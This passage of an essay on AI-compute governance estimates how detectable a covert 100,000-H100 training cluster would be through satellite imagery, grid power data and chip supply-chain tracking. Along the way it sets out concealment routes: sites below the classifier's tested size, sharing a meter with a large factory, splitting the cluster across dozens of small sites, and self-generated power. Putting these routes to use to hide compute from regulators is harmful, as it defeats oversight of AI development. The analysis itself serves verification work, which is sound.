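| 100 | 0.1 MW | packaged air conditioners | on 43% of buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square meters, so a row of tall cooling towers beside it would look out of place. Chillers for 1,000 H100s would look normal on a hospital or a hotel, and the equipment for 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

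The percentages don't prove a sharp drop between 10,000 and 1,000 chips, since central chillers are about as rare overall as towers are on smaller buildings. Even 3% of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings is 177,000 buildings. The argument depends on an analyst or a computer program recognizing a mismatch between the cooling equipment and the size of the building.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. They report that it found every data center above 10 MW and missed every one below that size. It missed four in total, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, so the test included no data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW. The classifier could start to fail anywhere in that range.

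The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of large sites. If there were 20, a classifier that misses 14% of such sites would still have about a 5% chance of finding them all. If there were 100, a classifier that misses 3% would have about the same chance.

The difficulty of a real search also depends on the number of false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged one commercial building in a thousand, it would produce about 5,900 false leads in the United States alone. By comparison, Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, though they thought this was probably an undercount. Somebody would have to check the false leads using permits, sharper images or a visit.

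Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Parshall also writes that satellites can readily detect sites above about 10 MW, but he cites their paper for this, so his claim isn't independent evidence.

The threshold in H100-equivalents will also rise as chips improve, because satellite images show cooling equipment, which depends on megawatts. At 0.44 kW per H100-equivalent, a 10 MW site full of Vera Rubin chips has about 23,000 H100-equivalents. The hypothetical cluster is well above 10 MW with any of the chips in the first table, but it falls from 16 times that level with H100s to about 4 times with Vera Rubin.

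### Looking from the grid

Searchers can also look for the cluster's electricity use, whatever the building looks like. A cluster of this size needs its own substation and a supply agreement, so if it buys power from the grid, the utility knows it has a very large customer. The customer may have lied about why it needs the power, but its pattern of consumption could expose the lie. Most businesses use much less electricity at night, while a training cluster runs around the clock. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, Parshall found only six whose average load was typically above 90% of their monthly peak.

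A cluster that shares a meter with a factory is harder to notice. Parshall works out how large a covert cluster would have to be to finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about two years, at 40% of the H100's peak rate:

- 10²⁷ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 740 days × 86,400 seconds) = about 19,800 chips
- 20,000 × 1 kW × 1.6 (cooling) = 32 MW

He assumes that the factory would have to use at least five times as much power as the cluster, because otherwise the extra load would be noticeable. About fifty American industrial sites average 150 MW or more, which is roughly large enough. They include refineries, steel mills, metal smelters and semiconductor plants, all in industries with extensive public records. An inspector could plausibly visit them all.

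By the same rule, 100,000 H100s would draw 160 MW and need a host site that uses an average of 800 MW, as much as San Diego. Few industrial sites, if any, use that much power.

The count of fifty depends on two assumptions. Parshall adds 60% for cooling, which is more than a well-designed data center needs. At 30%, the 20,000 chips would draw 26 MW, so hosts averaging 130 MW would qualify and the list would be longer. The second assumption, the five-to-one rule, is a judgment rather than a measured limit of detection.

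Utilities have found much smaller loads than these. Illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia stole about 850 gigawatt-hours a year in the early 2010s, an average of 97 MW. That is less than the hypothetical cluster would draw, and Parshall estimates that the theft was spread over some 4,000 buildings. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters. A gap meant that someone there was taking unmetered power. BC Hydro eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

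The method would not work in the same way if the cluster's operator paid for its electricity, because there would be no gap between the electricity supplied and the electricity billed. The cluster's consumption would instead appear on a meter, and the utility could check it against the customer's stated business.

Splitting the chips among several sites makes each one harder to notice but gives inspectors more chances. A group of 2,048 H100s draws about 3.3 MW, and Parshall's inspection figures imply that around 690 American sites could mask one. Dividing 100,000 chips into groups of that size takes 49 sites. If inspectors chose sites at random from the 690:

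chance of missing all 49 = (1 − 49 ÷ 690)ⁿ

After 41 inspections, there is a 5% chance that inspectors have found none of the 49 sites, provided they recognize the chips when they see them. Finding one site wouldn't reveal the other 48, but it would expose the project.

Parshall's results apply to a country searching its own territory, with meters it can trust and the legal power to inspect. He also leaves out sites that generate all their own power. The results don't help a government search a rival's territory without the rival's cooperation.

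### What a determined state might still hide

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are much less optimistic about finding sites. They consider a state that splits 100,000 H100s among 20 data centers of 5,000 chips each and trains one model across all of them. Each site would draw about 6 MW, the same as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could probably hide every one. We can't tell whether Clymer's classifier would find these sites, because its test included none in that power range.

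Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a single hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out" if the owner actively conceals it, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Neither conclusion comes from an experiment, and they acknowledge that the effect of active concealment is very uncertain. Testing these conclusions would require one team to build or simulate a concealed site and another to look for it, and the results might well be secret.

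Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should concentrate on tracking chips from the factory onward rather than looking for buildings. Fewer than 20 fabrication plants make advanced AI chips, but there are hundreds or thousands of medium and large data centers, most without AI chips. Parts of the supply chain are even more concentrated. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Scher and Thiergart still recommend monitoring data center construction.

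Tracking new chips doesn't locate those that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership data, which trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to a named company. The other 4.5 million divide into:

- 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to China but not to a particular company
- 3.36 million with other owners, including smaller companies whose identity is no secret

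Most of the 4.5 million chips are therefore untraced only in that the data don't name their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could identify many of those owners, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. The hypothetical cluster would need a tenth of that million, so the supply of chips doesn't rule it out. But its chips would have to be in one place, not scattered among thousands of small buyers.

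Some forecasters consider larger projects possible. *Additional research for Plan A*, background research for a scenario about slowing AI development, gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before accounting for the chance of detection. This is a forecast of what a state might set aside in the future, not a count of chips missing today.

Evidence of the hypothetical cluster would be strongest if a company built it in a country with public permits, independent utilities and a free press, where a single 100,000-chip site would be very hard to keep secret for the year or more that construction takes. If a state built it on its own territory, searchers would depend much more on satellites, chip records and people willing to talk. They would probably notice a large new site with visible cooling, but they might take longer to work out what it was.

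### Is missing coverage a sign of hiding?

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI's selection rules can explain much of the gap, so the gap alone does not show that owners are hiding the rest. Epoch AI mostly lists American sites, gives priority to large ones and, with some exceptions, leaves out any that opened before 2024. Many data centers below 100 MW are missing, and together they could hold a lot of chips.

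The growth of the database points the same way. In November 2025, coverage was only 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. It has since tripled, partly because Epoch AI widened its search. Much of what was missing a year ago was therefore missing because nobody had added it yet. (Koopmanschap and Barten still use the 15% figure, which makes the gap look larger than it now is.)

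Incomplete coverage would be evidence of hiding only if it were more likely with a hidden cluster than without one. A secret site with 100,000 chips would hold about 0.5% of the 20.2 million chips in the ownership data. If all chips counted equally, removing the site from the world total would raise coverage from 46.0% to 46.2%. That change is too small to detect in an estimate whose confidence interval is 49 percentage points wide. Given the same uncertainty, even 79% coverage wouldn't prove that there are no hidden clusters.

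A specific mismatch would be much better evidence than a gap in a worldwide total, because it gives an estimator a place to start investigating. Examples would be 100,000 chips shipped to a buyer with no data center large enough to hold them, or a new 150 MW substation beside a building whose stated use needs only a few megawatts. The estimator might find an innocent explanation, such as chips waiting in a warehouse or a site under construction.

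### Secret owners, users and workloads

A "secret data center" is often one whose existence is public but whose owner, user or purpose isn't. In Mississippi, the public knew about plans for two data centers before it knew that the company behind them was Amazon. An unfamiliar name on a permit can delay identification longer, but Business Insider has shown that researchers can often trace such names to a parent company.

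It can be harder to find out who uses a site. Epoch AI is confident that Amazon owns the chips at the Madison Mega Site, but it marks Anthropic as a "speculative" user. AI companies rent computing capacity from cloud providers, and the terms for a particular data center are often secret. Researchers can sometimes identify the user from a contract. DataOne's customer is Nebius, a Dutch company with a $17 billion agreement to supply Microsoft, according to Floodlight. Not knowing the user doesn't affect estimates of the site's power or cost, but it makes it harder to estimate how much computing any one AI company has.

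The workload is the hardest of these to determine from outside. The same chips, coolers and substation can support either training or inference, which is answering users' requests, and both look the same in a satellite image. Power data may help distinguish them. Parshall cites a 2026 study by Kimpson and colleagues, who distinguished training from inference by the rhythm of the power draw at a facility's meter, and he reports that he can do the same further up the grid. Such analysis requires detailed readings from a utility or the site itself. Baker and colleagues propose security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them and sensors that measure their power use, but engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of these devices.
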